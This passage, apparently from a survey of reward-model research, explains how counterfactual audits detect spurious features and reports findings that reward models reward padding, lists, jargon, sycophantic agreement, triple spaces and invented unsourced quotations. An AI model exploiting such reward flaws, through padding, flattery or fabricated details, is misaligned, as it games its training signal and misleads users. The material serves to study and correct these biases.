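Developers could break this tie by asking labellers to compare padded answers with plain ones. But if most labellers chose the padded answers, the developers would still have to decide whether the length had misled the labellers or whether the labellers valued something in the extra words, such as a friendlier tone. Collecting more votes won't settle this, because the question is which preferences the score ought to follow.

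### A statistical definition

Lamparth and colleagues give a precise definition of a spurious feature. Let $R(x,y)$ be the true reward, the score that response $y$ to prompt $x$ really deserves, and let $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$ be a list of measurable features such as length or expressed confidence. Feature $\phi_i$ is spurious if, once the prompt and the other features are fixed, the expected true reward does not depend on it:

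$$\mathbb{E}\big[R \mid x, \phi_1, \dots, \phi_K\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[R \mid x, (\phi_j)_{j \neq i}\big].$$

The average runs over a particular collection of prompts and responses, the audit distribution.

In the painkiller example, whether length counts as relevant depends on which features the tester lists. If length is the only one, it is relevant, because long answers are worth 0.6 on average and short ones 0.1. If the tester adds "contains the warning", length becomes spurious for the same answers, because any answer with the warning is worth 1 and any answer without it is worth 0, whatever its length. The result also depends on the collection of answers, since length would be spurious with either list if long and short answers contained the warning equally often. Lamparth and colleagues accept that their definition may count partly informative features such as length as relevant when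 they correlate with the true reward.

The definition also doesn't work for the patient's sex. It holds the whole prompt fixed, which fixes the patient, so it classifies every feature of the prompt alone as spurious, including sex in the question about the acne medicine. An audit of prompts needs a similar condition that fixes only the prompt's *other* features. The result then depends again on which features are on the list. If the list includes whether the patient could become pregnant, sex may add nothing further. Testers can therefore narrow some disputes by stating in both prompts that the patient cannot become pregnant, then checking whether sex still changes the margin.

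Above all, nobody can observe $R$. The definition makes the question of relevance exact, but the tester has to answer it. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge a similar point when they remark that anyone who tries to remove a feature's influence has thereby declared that feature spurious.

Wrongly declaring a difference irrelevant can harm a model. In one experiment, they trained a small Llama model with GRPO and subtracted points for every token. Under the heaviest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 tokens to 170, and accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. They attribute the fall to the model learning to sound more confident instead of writing at length, so the result shows that penalizing length can make answers worse, but not that the missing words contained the missing facts.

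### Drawing the line in practice

Developers have mostly relied on experts, votes, written principles or another language model to label which differences are morally irrelevant. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models and found that 52 compare the models' answers with a reference standard, often from crowdworkers or experts. They object that reasonable people can disagree about moral questions, so there is often no single correct answer to compare with. They also found that almost all the papers use scenarios in which the morally relevant features already stand out. The people who wrote the scenarios had therefore decided what was relevant before any model was tested.

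Experts are most useful when relevance depends on facts. A pharmacologist may know that a drug affects women differently, which most annotators would miss. But knowing pharmacology doesn't help someone decide whether advice about end-of-life care should change with the patient's religion. A labelling policy can at least allow for such cases. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a policy developed with domain experts. Under that policy, 466 of 2,582 prompt pairs (18%) went into a class where either equal or different treatment is acceptable, so a gap in the scores for those pairs is not evidence of an error.

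Annotator votes draw on more points of view, but a majority label doesn't show how close the vote was. Suppose 55% of people think a feature is relevant, and a panel of five decides by majority. The panel will call the feature relevant about 59% of the time, and two separate panels will reach opposite decisions about 48% of the time. A reward model that matched one panel's labels perfectly would often fail an audit based on the other's. The disagreement would look like noise in the labels, although every panellist might have a settled and defensible view. Larger panels would agree with each other more often, but only because the 55% would outvote the 45% more reliably.

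An advantage of written principles is that people can read them and argue with them. Wang and colleagues suggest John Rawls's difference principle as a guide, under which social and economic inequalities should be arranged to benefit the least advantaged most. Many people reject that principle, and those who accept it can disagree about who is least advantaged in a given case. The law is more definite, but it doesn't determine what is moral. Wang and colleagues note that their legal questions include some exceptions to anti-discrimination law that may seem morally good and others that may seem bad, and the answers reflect US law at the end of 2024. It is also hard to decide how broad a principle should be. "Ignore all protected characteristics" is easy to apply but gives the wrong answer about the hijab. Adding "unless they matter" leaves the decision to whoever applies the principle.

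A language model can label thousands of pairs cheaply, but its judgements of relevance may be poor. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, asked ten models whether group membership should matter in a question before asking for the answer. They used Wang and colleagues' four value-based question sets, in which it should matter in exactly half the questions. The models judged that it mattered in 0.05% to 100% of the questions, depending on the model and the set. GPT-5.6 Luna judged that it mattered in 97% of the questions about affirmative action and 11% of those about cultural appropriation. A better procedure might well improve these judgements, because the models had to reply with a single token, which left no room for reasoning, and the prompts called the two options "liberty" and "difference".

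Asking about relevance first helped the final answers, giving the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. But on two of the four question sets, the final answers changed little when the researchers supplied the opposite relevance labels instead of the correct ones, so a model can have the right label and still not use it.

The figure of 50% is a moral assumption. The affirmative action questions ask whether there should be a greater effort to recruit members of a particular group into an occupation, and the answer key marks yes as correct when the group is underrepresented. Someone who opposes affirmative action on principle would answer that group membership doesn't matter in any of the 2,000 questions. The benchmark would give that person a difference awareness score of zero, the same as a model that could not tell the groups apart.

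## How is a counterfactual audit of a reward model carried out?

In a counterfactual audit, the tester first names a feature and explains why it should not affect the score. The tester then builds pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature, checks that nothing else changed, and scores both versions. Almost any edit changes the score a little, so the tester also measures the effect of harmless edits, then reports the size and direction of the feature's effect.

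A tester's reason for expecting a score to change or stay the same determines which score changes count as errors. For example, one tester may think that padding, or repeating what an answer has already said, makes no difference to quality, so the score should stay the same. Another may think that it wastes the reader's time, so the score should fall slightly. Both would call a higher score an error, but only the first would object to a slightly lower one. If testers write down their reasons before scoring, they can't decide afterwards that the feature was relevant.

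### Building the pairs

Comparing responses that already exist would take less work. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) grouped solutions to maths problems by length and averaged the scores in each group. For their own reward model, the standard deviation of these averages was only 0.03. But long and short solutions often belong to different problems, and each problem's scores include an arbitrary constant. The solutions may also differ in clarity or difficulty. The averages could therefore stay flat even if the model rewards length, or change with length even if it doesn't. Counterfactual pairs avoid this because both versions come from the same text.

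For some features, a program can make the edit by fixed rules. Demir and colleagues swap gendered words such as "mother" and "father", and swap "black" and "white" to change race. Their program uses the neighbouring words to decide whether "her" becomes "him" or "his", and leaves phrases such as "Black Friday" and "white wine" unchanged. Applying the swap twice restores the original text. The rules don't change names, so "Maria" stays "Maria" when "she" becomes "he".

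Other rules delete text. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) applied six rules to 46,500 model outputs to remove formatting, closing summaries, repetition, lists of resources, disclaimers and stock phrases, without changing the remaining words. Such rules can delete too much. Only 87% of the sentences the disclaimer rule removed were disclaimers, but the summary rule removed no final answers in 10,907 rewrites.

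Tone, confidence and complexity can't be reduced to a list of words, so testers usually ask a language model to rewrite the response. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a system that searches for features automatically, first has a model pick out the words that express the feature, which keeps the edit local. It then edits in both directions, adding the feature to the lower-scoring of two responses and removing it from the higher-scoring one. Two language models rated the edits from 1 to 10, with averages between 9.2 and 9.6, compared with 1.8 to 4.2 for random edits. One of the raters had also made the edits, but the other gave similar ratings.

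Even when the average is high, some pairs may differ in more than the intended feature. In one of their examples, the prompt is "Why are waves always on land?" and the feature is asking the user to clarify the question. The edit replaced an irrelevant closing question about waves on the moon with a question about which kind of wave the user meant, and the score rose by 2.5 points. Removing a similar request from a better response lowered its score by only 0.3. Comparing the two edits makes it easier to notice that part of the 2.5-point rise may come from deleting the question about the moon.

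Ideally, the people who check the pairs don't know the scores. *CleanScore* (2026), an audit of benchmark questions, also checks rewrites automatically, on the assumption that a rewrite that has become harder or lost information should make more than one model fail. A tester could similarly reread any edited response that several unrelated reward models score much lower than the original. Rewrites can also change too little. One in *CleanScore* changed only one word in nineteen, turning a discounted bag into a discounted jacket.

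### Measuring the difference

Suppose the tester edits $N$ responses. Write $y_i$ for the original response to prompt $x_i$ and $y_i'$ for the edited version. The mean score change is

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[r(x_i,y_i') - r(x_i,y_i)\big].$$

If the edit adds the feature, a positive $D$ means the feature raises the score on average. Increases and decreases cancel in $D$, so the tester should also report the mean absolute change. If half the edits raise the score by 0.5 and half lower it by 0.5, $D$ is 0 but the mean absolute change is 0.5.

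Two further measures use a second response to each prompt. Let $m_i$ be the reward margin between the two responses before the edit and $m_i'$ the margin afterwards. The mean margin change $C$ and the share of preferences reversed $F$ are

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(m_i' - m_i), \qquad F = \frac{\text{number of cases where } m_i \text{ and } m_i' \text{ have opposite signs}}{N}.$$

For example, a user asks how to get candle wax out of a tablecloth. Answer A scores 2.0, and answer B, which leaves out a step, scores 1.4. The margin is 0.6, so the model prefers A with probability 0.65. The tester then pads B with two sentences that repeat its advice, and its score rises to 2.3. The margin is now −0.3 and the probability falls to 0.43, so the model now prefers B. For this single comparison, $D$ is 0.9, $C$ is −0.9 and $F$ is 1. If the padding does not change B's value, at least one of B's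 two scores is wrong by 0.45 or more.

$F$ depends on how close the answers' scores were to begin with. If A had led by 2.0 points, the same 0.9-point reward for padding B would not have reversed the ranking. Testers will therefore find more reversals with closely scored pairs than with pairs whose scores are far apart, so they should report the starting margins along with $F$.

Now suppose the tester keeps both original answers but changes the prompt so that the user mentions being a retired teacher. A now scores 5.0 and B scores 4.4. Both scores are 3.0 points higher, but the margin is still 0.6 and $C$ is 0. Training doesn't determine the constant added to every score for a given prompt, so the 3.0-point increase doesn't show how the model treats retired teachers.

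An audit by Demir and colleagues found both a raw gap and a change in margin. They took responses that contained none of the demographic words on their list and scored each one under two prompts that differed only in race. Scores averaged 0.243 higher when the prompt said "white" than when it said "black", but that gap could come entirely from the prompts' constants. The gap was 0.331 for responses that a language model had written for the "white" prompt and 0.153 for those it had written for the "black" prompt. The difference of 0.178 is a change in margin, and the equivalent figure for gender was 0.291.

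A reward model with a fixed scalar head gives the same input the same score every time, so the noise in an audit comes mainly from the edits and the choice of prompts. To estimate how much editing alone changes scores, the tester can also make a control edit to each response, about as large as the test edit but unrelated to the feature, such as replacing a few words with synonyms. If control edits produce a mean absolute change of 0.3, a change of 0.35 from padding is weak evidence that padding itself affects the score, while 0.9 is strong evidence.

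The choice of prompts adds sampling error. If the score changes have a standard deviation of 1.2 across 400 independent pairs, the standard error of $D$ is $1.2/\sqrt{400} = 0.06$, and the 95% interval extends about 0.12 on either side. Several edits of one response are not independent, so an audit that uses them can resample whole response pairs to get its interval, as He and colleagues did when they compared methods. This keeps all the results from one pair together.

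### When a rewrite changes something else

The main source of error is that a rewrite meant to change one feature also changes others. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, asked the language model GPT-4o to change only one feature of a text and found that it also corrected typos. To correct for this, they rewrite the text a second time to restore the original feature, and compare the two rewrites.

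One test measured whether starting a film review with a vowel affects its score, which it should not. One review began with "It" and contained many typos, and the reward model gave it −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points. GPT-4o then rewrote the rewrite to begin with "It" again. The typos stayed fixed and the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an estimated effect of zero.

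In general, let $w_i$ be 1 if response $y_i$ has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Write $y_i^{(1)}$ for the first rewrite, which switches the feature, and $y_i^{(2)}$ for the second, which switches it back. The estimated effect for each response is the score of the rewrite that has the feature minus the score of the rewrite that lacks it:

$$\delta_i = \begin{cases} r(x_i, y_i^{(2)}) - r(x_i, y_i^{(1)}) & \text{if } w_i = 1,\\[4pt] r(x_i, y_i^{(1)}) - r(x_i, y_i^{(2)}) & \text{if } w_i = 0.\end{cases}$$

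The mean of all the $\delta_i$ estimates the average effect of the feature. The tester can also average separately over responses that had the feature and those that didn't. These two averages can differ, because removing the feature may lower the reward more than adding it raises the reward.

The errors cancel under two assumptions. Suppose the score is a sum $g(w,z) + h(\xi)$, where $z$ stands for everything that rewriting leaves alone, such as the topic, and $\xi$ for everything that it may disturb, such as spelling. For a response that has the feature, comparing the original with a single rewrite gives

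$$g(1,z) - g(0,z) + h(\xi) - h(\xi'),$$

where $\xi'$ is the spelling after the rewrite. The last two terms are the error. Comparing the second rewrite with the first replaces them with $h(\xi'') - h(\xi')$. If rewriting affects spelling in the same way whether it adds or removes the feature, this difference is zero on average. Reber and colleagues prove that their estimates are then unbiased and approach the true effect as the number of responses grows.

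The vowel experiment added typos to a growing share of the words in reviews that started with a vowel. The single-rewrite estimate became steadily more negative, as did a simple comparison between these reviews and the rest, but RATE stayed near zero. A second test replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, whose output should hardly depend on length, and made long reviews increasingly likely to be positive. The simple comparison changed with the mix of reviews and the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards, but RATE again stayed near zero.

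On leading reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. The RATE paper suggests that much of what people call length bias may come from comparing responses that also differ in other ways. The true effects are not known for these models, so the evidence that RATE is more accurate comes from the two artificial tests. The method is cheap, because rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

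The first assumption also looks weakest for length. A language model may add facts when it lengthens an answer and drop them when it shortens one. The side effect then depends on the direction of the rewrite, so a second rewrite doesn't cancel it, and the estimate includes the value of the facts. To measure padding alone, a tester can add sentences that only repeat the answer. Reber and colleagues also acknowledge that the quality of a rewrite has no ground truth, so someone still has to read the texts.

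### Where the method comes from

Counterfactual audits grew out of research on fairness. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. Let $A$ be the protected attribute, $X$ the person's other observed features, $U$ the unobserved background factors, and $\hat Y_{A \leftarrow a'}$ the prediction if $A$ had been $a'$. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every outcome $y$ and every possible value $a'$,

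$$P\big(\hat Y_{A\leftarrow a}(U)=y \mid X=x, A=a\big) = P\big(\hat Y_{A\leftarrow a'}(U)=y \mid X=x, A=a\big).$$

Their example is a car insurer that charges more for red cars. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of a certain race also prefer red cars but have no more accidents than anyone else. The insurer never looks at race, but its prices are still unfair because some of these customers would have driven a car of another colour and paid less if they had been of a different race.

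The definition therefore lets some of a person's other features change along with the protected attribute, whereas a word swap holds the rest of the text fixed and measures only how the score responds to the word. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that counterfactual fairness requires first choosing which counterfactual worlds to consider. Testers face this choice even with short prompts. Suppose a man writes, "My wife and I want to adopt." If the tester makes the writer a woman and keeps "wife", the couple becomes a same-sex couple. Changing "wife" to "husband" keeps the couple opposite-sex, but the two prompts then differ in the sex of both people.

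Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, brought the idea to text. They found a classifier that rated "Some people are gay" as 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" as 2% likely. Their definition adds a tolerance $\varepsilon$. If $\Phi(x)$ is the set of counterfactual versions of text $x$, a classifier $f$ is fair when

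$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every text } x \text{ and every } x' \text{ in } \Phi(x).$$

Counterfactual token fairness is the special case where $\Phi$ replaces one identity group's term with another's. The definition lets testers leave out pairs that deserve different scores. For example, "That's so gay" is a common insult, unlike "That's so straight", so requiring equal toxicity scores for the two could harm gay people.

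Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, extended the requirement from demographic attributes to any feature $Z$ that should not influence a prediction. If $X(z)$ is the input as it would have been with $Z$ set to $z$, the predictor is counterfactually invariant when

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'.$$

They leave the analyst to judge which associations are spurious. To satisfy supervenience on a chosen base, a reward model would need to be invariant to every feature outside the base, including combinations of them. Invariance to one feature is not enough, because a model that ignores padding may still respond to bullet points. An audit can test only a sample of these features and combinations.

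### Changes that should matter

A model that gives every input the same score satisfies all three definitions. Kusner and colleagues note that their definition doesn't depend on how good the predictor is. When Veitch and colleagues penalised a classifier too heavily for depending on a spurious feature, it gave every input the same label, and its accuracy on the worst-served group of examples fell to zero.

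An invariance audit therefore needs a partner test with edits that ought to change the score. The tester might correct a wrong figure, add a missing step or delete a necessary warning, and predict the direction of the change in advance. If $y_k^+$ is the better version of response $k$ and $y_k^-$ the worse one, the sensitivity of the model over $K$ such pairs is

$$S = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } r(x_k,y_k^+) > r(x_k,y_k^-)}{K}.$$

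A model with constant scores has a sensitivity of 0, and one that scores at random has about 0.5.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, build both kinds of pair for training. To make a reward model sensitive to quality, they have a language model improve or damage one relevant attribute of an answer, such as its factual accuracy. To make it ignore style, they pair two answers with an unrelated question and label them a tie, since neither answers it. A tester could use the second method, which needs no rewriting. If a reward model reliably prefers the longer of two recipes as an answer to a tax question, the recipes' usefulness is unlikely to be the reason. The language model's rewrites are approximate and may change other attributes too, so the partner test needs the same checks as the main audit.

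When the edit is to the prompt, the partner test needs pairs where the best response depends on the feature. Demir and colleagues put 379 of their prompt pairs in this class and 1,737 in the class where the answers should match. In one example, the user asks for notable female filmmakers in one prompt and notable male filmmakers in the other. A list of women should score higher than a list of men under the first prompt and lower under the second, so a reward model that ignored gender would fail the test.

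The partner test also provides a scale for $D$ and $C$. Dividing every score by 100 would shrink both by that factor without changing any ranking. It would also shrink the effects of relevant edits by the same factor, so the ratio of $D$ or $C$ to those effects would stay the same. Suppose padding raises the score of the candle wax answer by 0.9 points, and supplying its missing step raises it by 1.2. Padding then raises the score 75% as much as supplying the missing step does, whatever the units.

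### A proposed specification

The following specification for a supervenience audit is a proposal, not an established standard. It assumes that the tester edits the response. If the tester edits the prompt instead, $C$ replaces $D$.

1. **Claim.** The tester names the feature, the kinds of prompt that the audit covers, and the reason why the feature should not affect the score. The claim also says whether a change in one direction would be acceptable.
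2. **Base.** The tester lists the features that must match within each pair, says who chose them, and reports disputed pairs separately.
3. **Pairs.** A program makes the edits by fixed rules where possible. Otherwise a language model rewrites each response twice, as in RATE. Some edits add the feature and others remove it.
4. **Checks.** Two people who don't know the scores read a random sample of the pairs and look for other differences. The report gives the share they reject.
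5. **Controls.** Each response also gets a control edit of similar size that does not involve the feature.
6. **Partner test.** The same responses get edits that should change the score, with the direction predicted in advance.
7. **Results.** The report gives $D$ with a 95% interval, the mean absolute change for real and control edits, $F$ with the starting margins, and $S$.
8. **Verdict.** Before scoring, the tester sets a limit on $D$, such as one tenth of the average effect of a relevant edit, and a minimum for $S$, such as 0.9. The model passes if the whole interval for $D$ is within the limit and $S$ reaches the minimum. It fails if the whole interval is outside the limit or $S$ is too low. Any other result is inconclusive.

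Requiring the whole interval to fall within the limit prevents a model from passing just because the audit was too small to detect an effect. If relevant edits change the score by 1.2 points on average, the limit is 0.12. With a standard deviation of 1.2, 400 pairs give an interval of about ±0.12, so the model could hardly pass even if $D$ were 0. With 1,600 pairs, the interval narrows to about ±0.06.

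A limit of one tenth may also be too high for some uses. In the ideal solution for policy training with $\beta = 0.1$, a premium of 0.12 points multiplies the odds of the favoured version over its rival by $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3. Developers who plan to train a policy this hard against the reward model should set a lower limit and collect more pairs.

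## Which superficial features do reward models pay for?

Much of the early evidence is about length. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained small Llama models with PPO on three sets of preference data. On WebGPT, a set of questions that call for long answers, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230 and the average reward rose by 0.82. When they compared answers of similar length from before and after training, the reward rose by only 0.02, so almost all of the gain came from writing more. They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Simulated annotators preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for answers trained with the learned reward. Length mattered less for technical questions from Stack Exchange, where about half the gain remained at similar length.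 SEAL (2024) later regressed reward scores on many desired and undesired features at once.

### Length can now cost points

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. Four were recent, and the fifth was an older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model. One of the recent models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, led RewardBench 2, a widely used ranking of reward models, at the time. For each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions, they took a wrong answer and two right ones, one short and one long. The wrong answers averaged 184 words and the short right answers 171. The long right answers, which were the short ones rewritten with more explanation and context, averaged 477.

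The first two columns of figures below show how often each model scored the right answer above the wrong one. The other two columns come from tests of hedging and of agreement with the user.

| Reward model | Short right answer wins | Long right answer wins | Accuracy lost when the right answer hedges | Follows a user's wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |
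| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |

DeBERTa has the old bias toward long answers. It couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones when they were about equally long, but it usually picked the right answer when that answer was much longer. The four recent models favor shorter answers instead. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long responses, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected.

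A small penalty for padding is defensible, but a penalty large enough to rank a wrong answer above a right one is hard to defend. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, this happened in an extra 25% of problems. Some of the drop in score may be justified, though, because a fairly small Llama model wrote the long versions and may have added mistakes.

The penalty also doesn't extend to every kind of prompt. When Fein and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each of several hundred general instructions, the average correlation between length and score within a prompt was +0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B and −0.06 for AllenAI-Llama-8B. So the Skywork model gave lower scores to long maths solutions but slightly higher scores to long answers elsewhere, which means "length bias" can run in either direction. The +0.13 is only a correlation, though, and longer answers to open questions may well be more complete.

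### Lists, jargon and vagueness

One way to check whether a preference is defensible is to ask people if they share it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used RATE's double rewrites to make responses longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer. Three people voted on each of 100 pairs per feature. Four reward models, all trained on the same preference dataset, and three language models acting as judges then evaluated the same pairs.

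The models scored the list version higher in 89.5% of pairs, but people mostly preferred it too, and the models disagreed with the majority vote in only about 15% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed in more than half, which is worse than chance. The training data may partly explain this. When only one of two responses contained jargon, annotators chose the response with jargon 54.4% of the time, and this slight preference may be enough to teach a model to reward technical vocabulary.

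Some jargon is useful to specialists, but the rewrites in this experiment added technical terms to answers to ordinary single-sentence questions, where they don't help most readers. Vagueness is even harder to justify, because the questions used to test it were about language processing research, and someone who asks such a question needs specific claims.

A reward model that agrees with people about lists may still be biased, because people may have the same bias. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models all favoured lists, links, bold text and emojis. It also reports that adding less than 1% biased data was enough to give a reward model a strong format bias.

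*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) tested seven formatting features on Skywork-V2-8B (Skywork-Llama-8B in the table). Over 512 mixed prompts, bold text was the only feature the model favoured. Over 64 requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists. The preference for lists is much easier to defend than the one for bold text, because it appears mainly where the reader has steps to follow and a list helps.

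Other models do let style outweigh quality. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on pairs of answers from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers and vote on them. They used pairs in which style conflicts with the voters' preference. The models agreed with the voters on 20% to 51% of these pairs, and four of the five scored below 37%. The test is a poor measure of general accuracy because it contains only hard cases, but a model that ignored style and had some ability to recognise a better answer should have scored above 50%.

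### Confidence

An answer that begins "I'm not entirely sure" tells the reader something about how far to trust it, so hedging is not a spurious feature in the way that extra spaces are. Whether it makes an answer better depends on whether the answer is right. Let $C$ be a correct answer and $I$ an incorrect one, and let $+U$ mark the addition of an expression of uncertainty. Fein and colleagues propose that a reward model that is capable of the task should satisfy

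$$r(C) \;\ge\; r(C+U) \;\ge\; r(I+U) \;\ge\; r(I).$$

Hedging makes a right answer worse but reduces the harm of a wrong one. A hedged right answer should still rank above any wrong answer.

They tested this ranking on four sets of questions covering maths, general knowledge and reasoning, and all five models violated it. Adding a hedge before the right answer made it outscore a plainly stated wrong answer less often, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. When both answers were wrong and only one hedged, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged one higher in just 2.4% of questions from MMLU, a large set of exam questions. The exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, where the wrong answers are chosen to be believable. It scored the hedged wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time.

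Some reward models prefer plain answers almost as strongly on questions they get wrong as on questions they get right. Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the plain version of the right answer on 99.7% of the MMLU questions it ranked correctly and 98.6% of those it ranked incorrectly. This weakens one possible defence of the preference, which is that a reward model can't identify which answers are wrong and should prefer the plain version of any answer it rates as right.

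A second test attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to the right answer and recorded which label earned the highest score. If a model rewarded high confidence only where it could identify the right answer, its choice of label would correlate strongly with its accuracy. The correlation was 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, 0.07 for the smallest Skywork model and about zero for DeBERTa. Skywork-Llama-8B's choice of label therefore depends somewhat on whether it can identify the right answer, even though it almost always penalises a hedge written in words.

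### Agreeing with the user

To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt in which the user suggests an answer. They kept only the questions for which a model scored the right option highest without the suggestion. This makes the test fairer, since deferring to the user may be sensible when one doesn't know the answer. When the suggestion was wrong, the models still scored it highest in 24% to 63% of cases.

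The averages hide large differences between subjects. Skywork-Llama-8B switched to a wrong suggested answer on 11.7% of PlausibleQA questions but on 51.0% of the maths questions. DeBERTa chose the suggested answer in 63% of cases when it was wrong and 60% when it was right, although it had picked the right answer to all of these questions without a suggestion. The extra sentence in the prompt seems to disrupt its choices more than it biases them toward agreement.

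The user's opinion doesn't change which option is correct, so the preference fails the relevance test here. The opinion can still be relevant in other ways, since someone who has just stated a mistaken belief may need a gentler explanation than someone who merely asked. Flattery without any factual error is harder to judge. In the votes Bharadwaj and colleagues collected, people preferred the flattering version about half the time. The reward models did so at a similar rate, though often on different pairs.

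### The order of the options

A reward model scores one response at a time, so it can't favour whichever response comes first, as the Gemma-4 judges did, but it can still be affected by the order of options within a prompt. Fein and colleagues moved the correct answer to multiple-choice questions between positions A, B, C and D and measured accuracy at each position. The standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across positions was 15 to 28 percentage points, depending on the question set. For the recent models, it ranged from 0.8 points (Skywork-Llama-8B on MMLU) to 17.2 points (the smallest Skywork model on maths).

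The order of the options still affected accuracy when they were written as a sentence instead of a lettered list. On maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy differed by 24.3 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last. On questions from BigBench, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, the difference was zero. DeBERTa favoured the last option, and the recent models generally favoured the first.

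Sensitivity to option order is the hardest of these effects to excuse, because reordering the options can't change which one is right unless an option refers to the others, as "all of the above" does.

### Resemblance to particular models

Fein and colleagues also asked whether reward models favour text that sounds like a particular language model. They measured how probable language model $m$ finds a response $y$ to prompt $x$, compared with how probable other language models find it:

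$$s_m(y \mid x) = \frac{\log P_m(y \mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)}, \qquad \Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \underset{p \neq m}{\text{median}}\; s_p(y \mid x).$$

Dividing by the number of bytes keeps length alone from making a response look improbable. Subtracting the median removes whatever makes a response typical of every model. A high $\Delta s_m$ then means that the response is more typical of $m$ than of the other nine models.

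Across 4,800 responses, the correlation between $\Delta s_m$ and the reward averaged between 0.08 and 0.12 in magnitude for the five reward models, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation in score rankings. Some individual correlations were larger. All five models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37.

This is weaker evidence than the other results, because nobody edited a response to sound more like Qwen and checked whether the score rose. Text typical of a better language model may just be better text. That would fit with the three Skywork models giving lower scores to text typical of Llama 2, a much older family, although DeBERTa gave it higher ones. Reward models also don't always favour the style of the language model they were built from. The smallest Skywork model started from Qwen3-0.6B, and its correlation with that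 model's style was −0.05. If a preference for style remains when quality is equal, it fails the relevance test, since a user gains nothing from an answer that sounds like Qwen.

### Searching for unsuspected features

All of these tests start from a feature that somebody already suspected. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy wanted to find the others, and built a search that needs no list:

1. The researchers choose a topic, such as requests for the assistant's opinion on political figures, and a language model writes prompts about it. Six open models, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, answer them. The reward model scores the answers.
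2. A language model reads several answers to the same prompt with their scores and proposes features that separate the high scores from the low ones. It sees the scores upside down. It therefore believes that it is looking for features of *bad* answers, which encourages it to propose things that people would dislike. Merging similar proposals leaves 64 candidates.
3. Another language model rewrites answers to add each candidate feature and change as little else as possible. The search records the average change in the reward, $R(A)$, for each feature $A$. A judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the versions with and without the feature, and $J(A)$ is the share of comparisons that the version with the feature wins.
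4. The search keeps the candidates that best combine a high $R(A)$ with a low $J(A)$. A language model suggests four variations on each survivor, and these return to step 3. After five rounds, about ten candidates are left.
5. Three language models from different companies repeat the rewrites on new prompts. A candidate passes if the reward model clearly favours it ($R(A) > 0$) and the judge clearly does not ($J(A) < 0.5$). The researchers then read what remains and remove duplicates and anything that people wouldn't mind.

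The search on Skywork-V2-8B used 20 topics and produced 17 candidates from seven of them. Ten of the candidates held up on a final set of unseen prompts.

The model often gives a higher score to an answer with three spaces between words, which was the strangest finding. The search reached this feature by accident. One of the sampled answers contained a typo, so the first candidate was "minor spelling or typographical errors", which lowered the reward by 0.40. Repeated words, a variation on it, lowered the reward further. The search then tried extra spacing, which raised the reward by 0.91, and triple spaces, which raised it by 0.41 even though the judge preferred them in only 3% of comparisons. A stricter search would have abandoned this line at the first step because typos lowered the score. The preference for triple spaces appeared in most conversational topics. It fails the relevance test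 because triple spaces benefit no reader, and it fails the situation test because the words are identical.

The other main finding concerns invented facts. One topic consisted of questions about plausible events that never happened. In the search, adding a short, unsourced quotation from a named official appeared to raise the score. In one pair, the original answer says that a rumour about a video game can't be confirmed, and the rewrite adds a denial that the game's developer never issued. The researchers then wrote a broader description of the feature themselves, covering specific false details that are not obviously wrong. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred the answers containing them in only 16% of comparisons.

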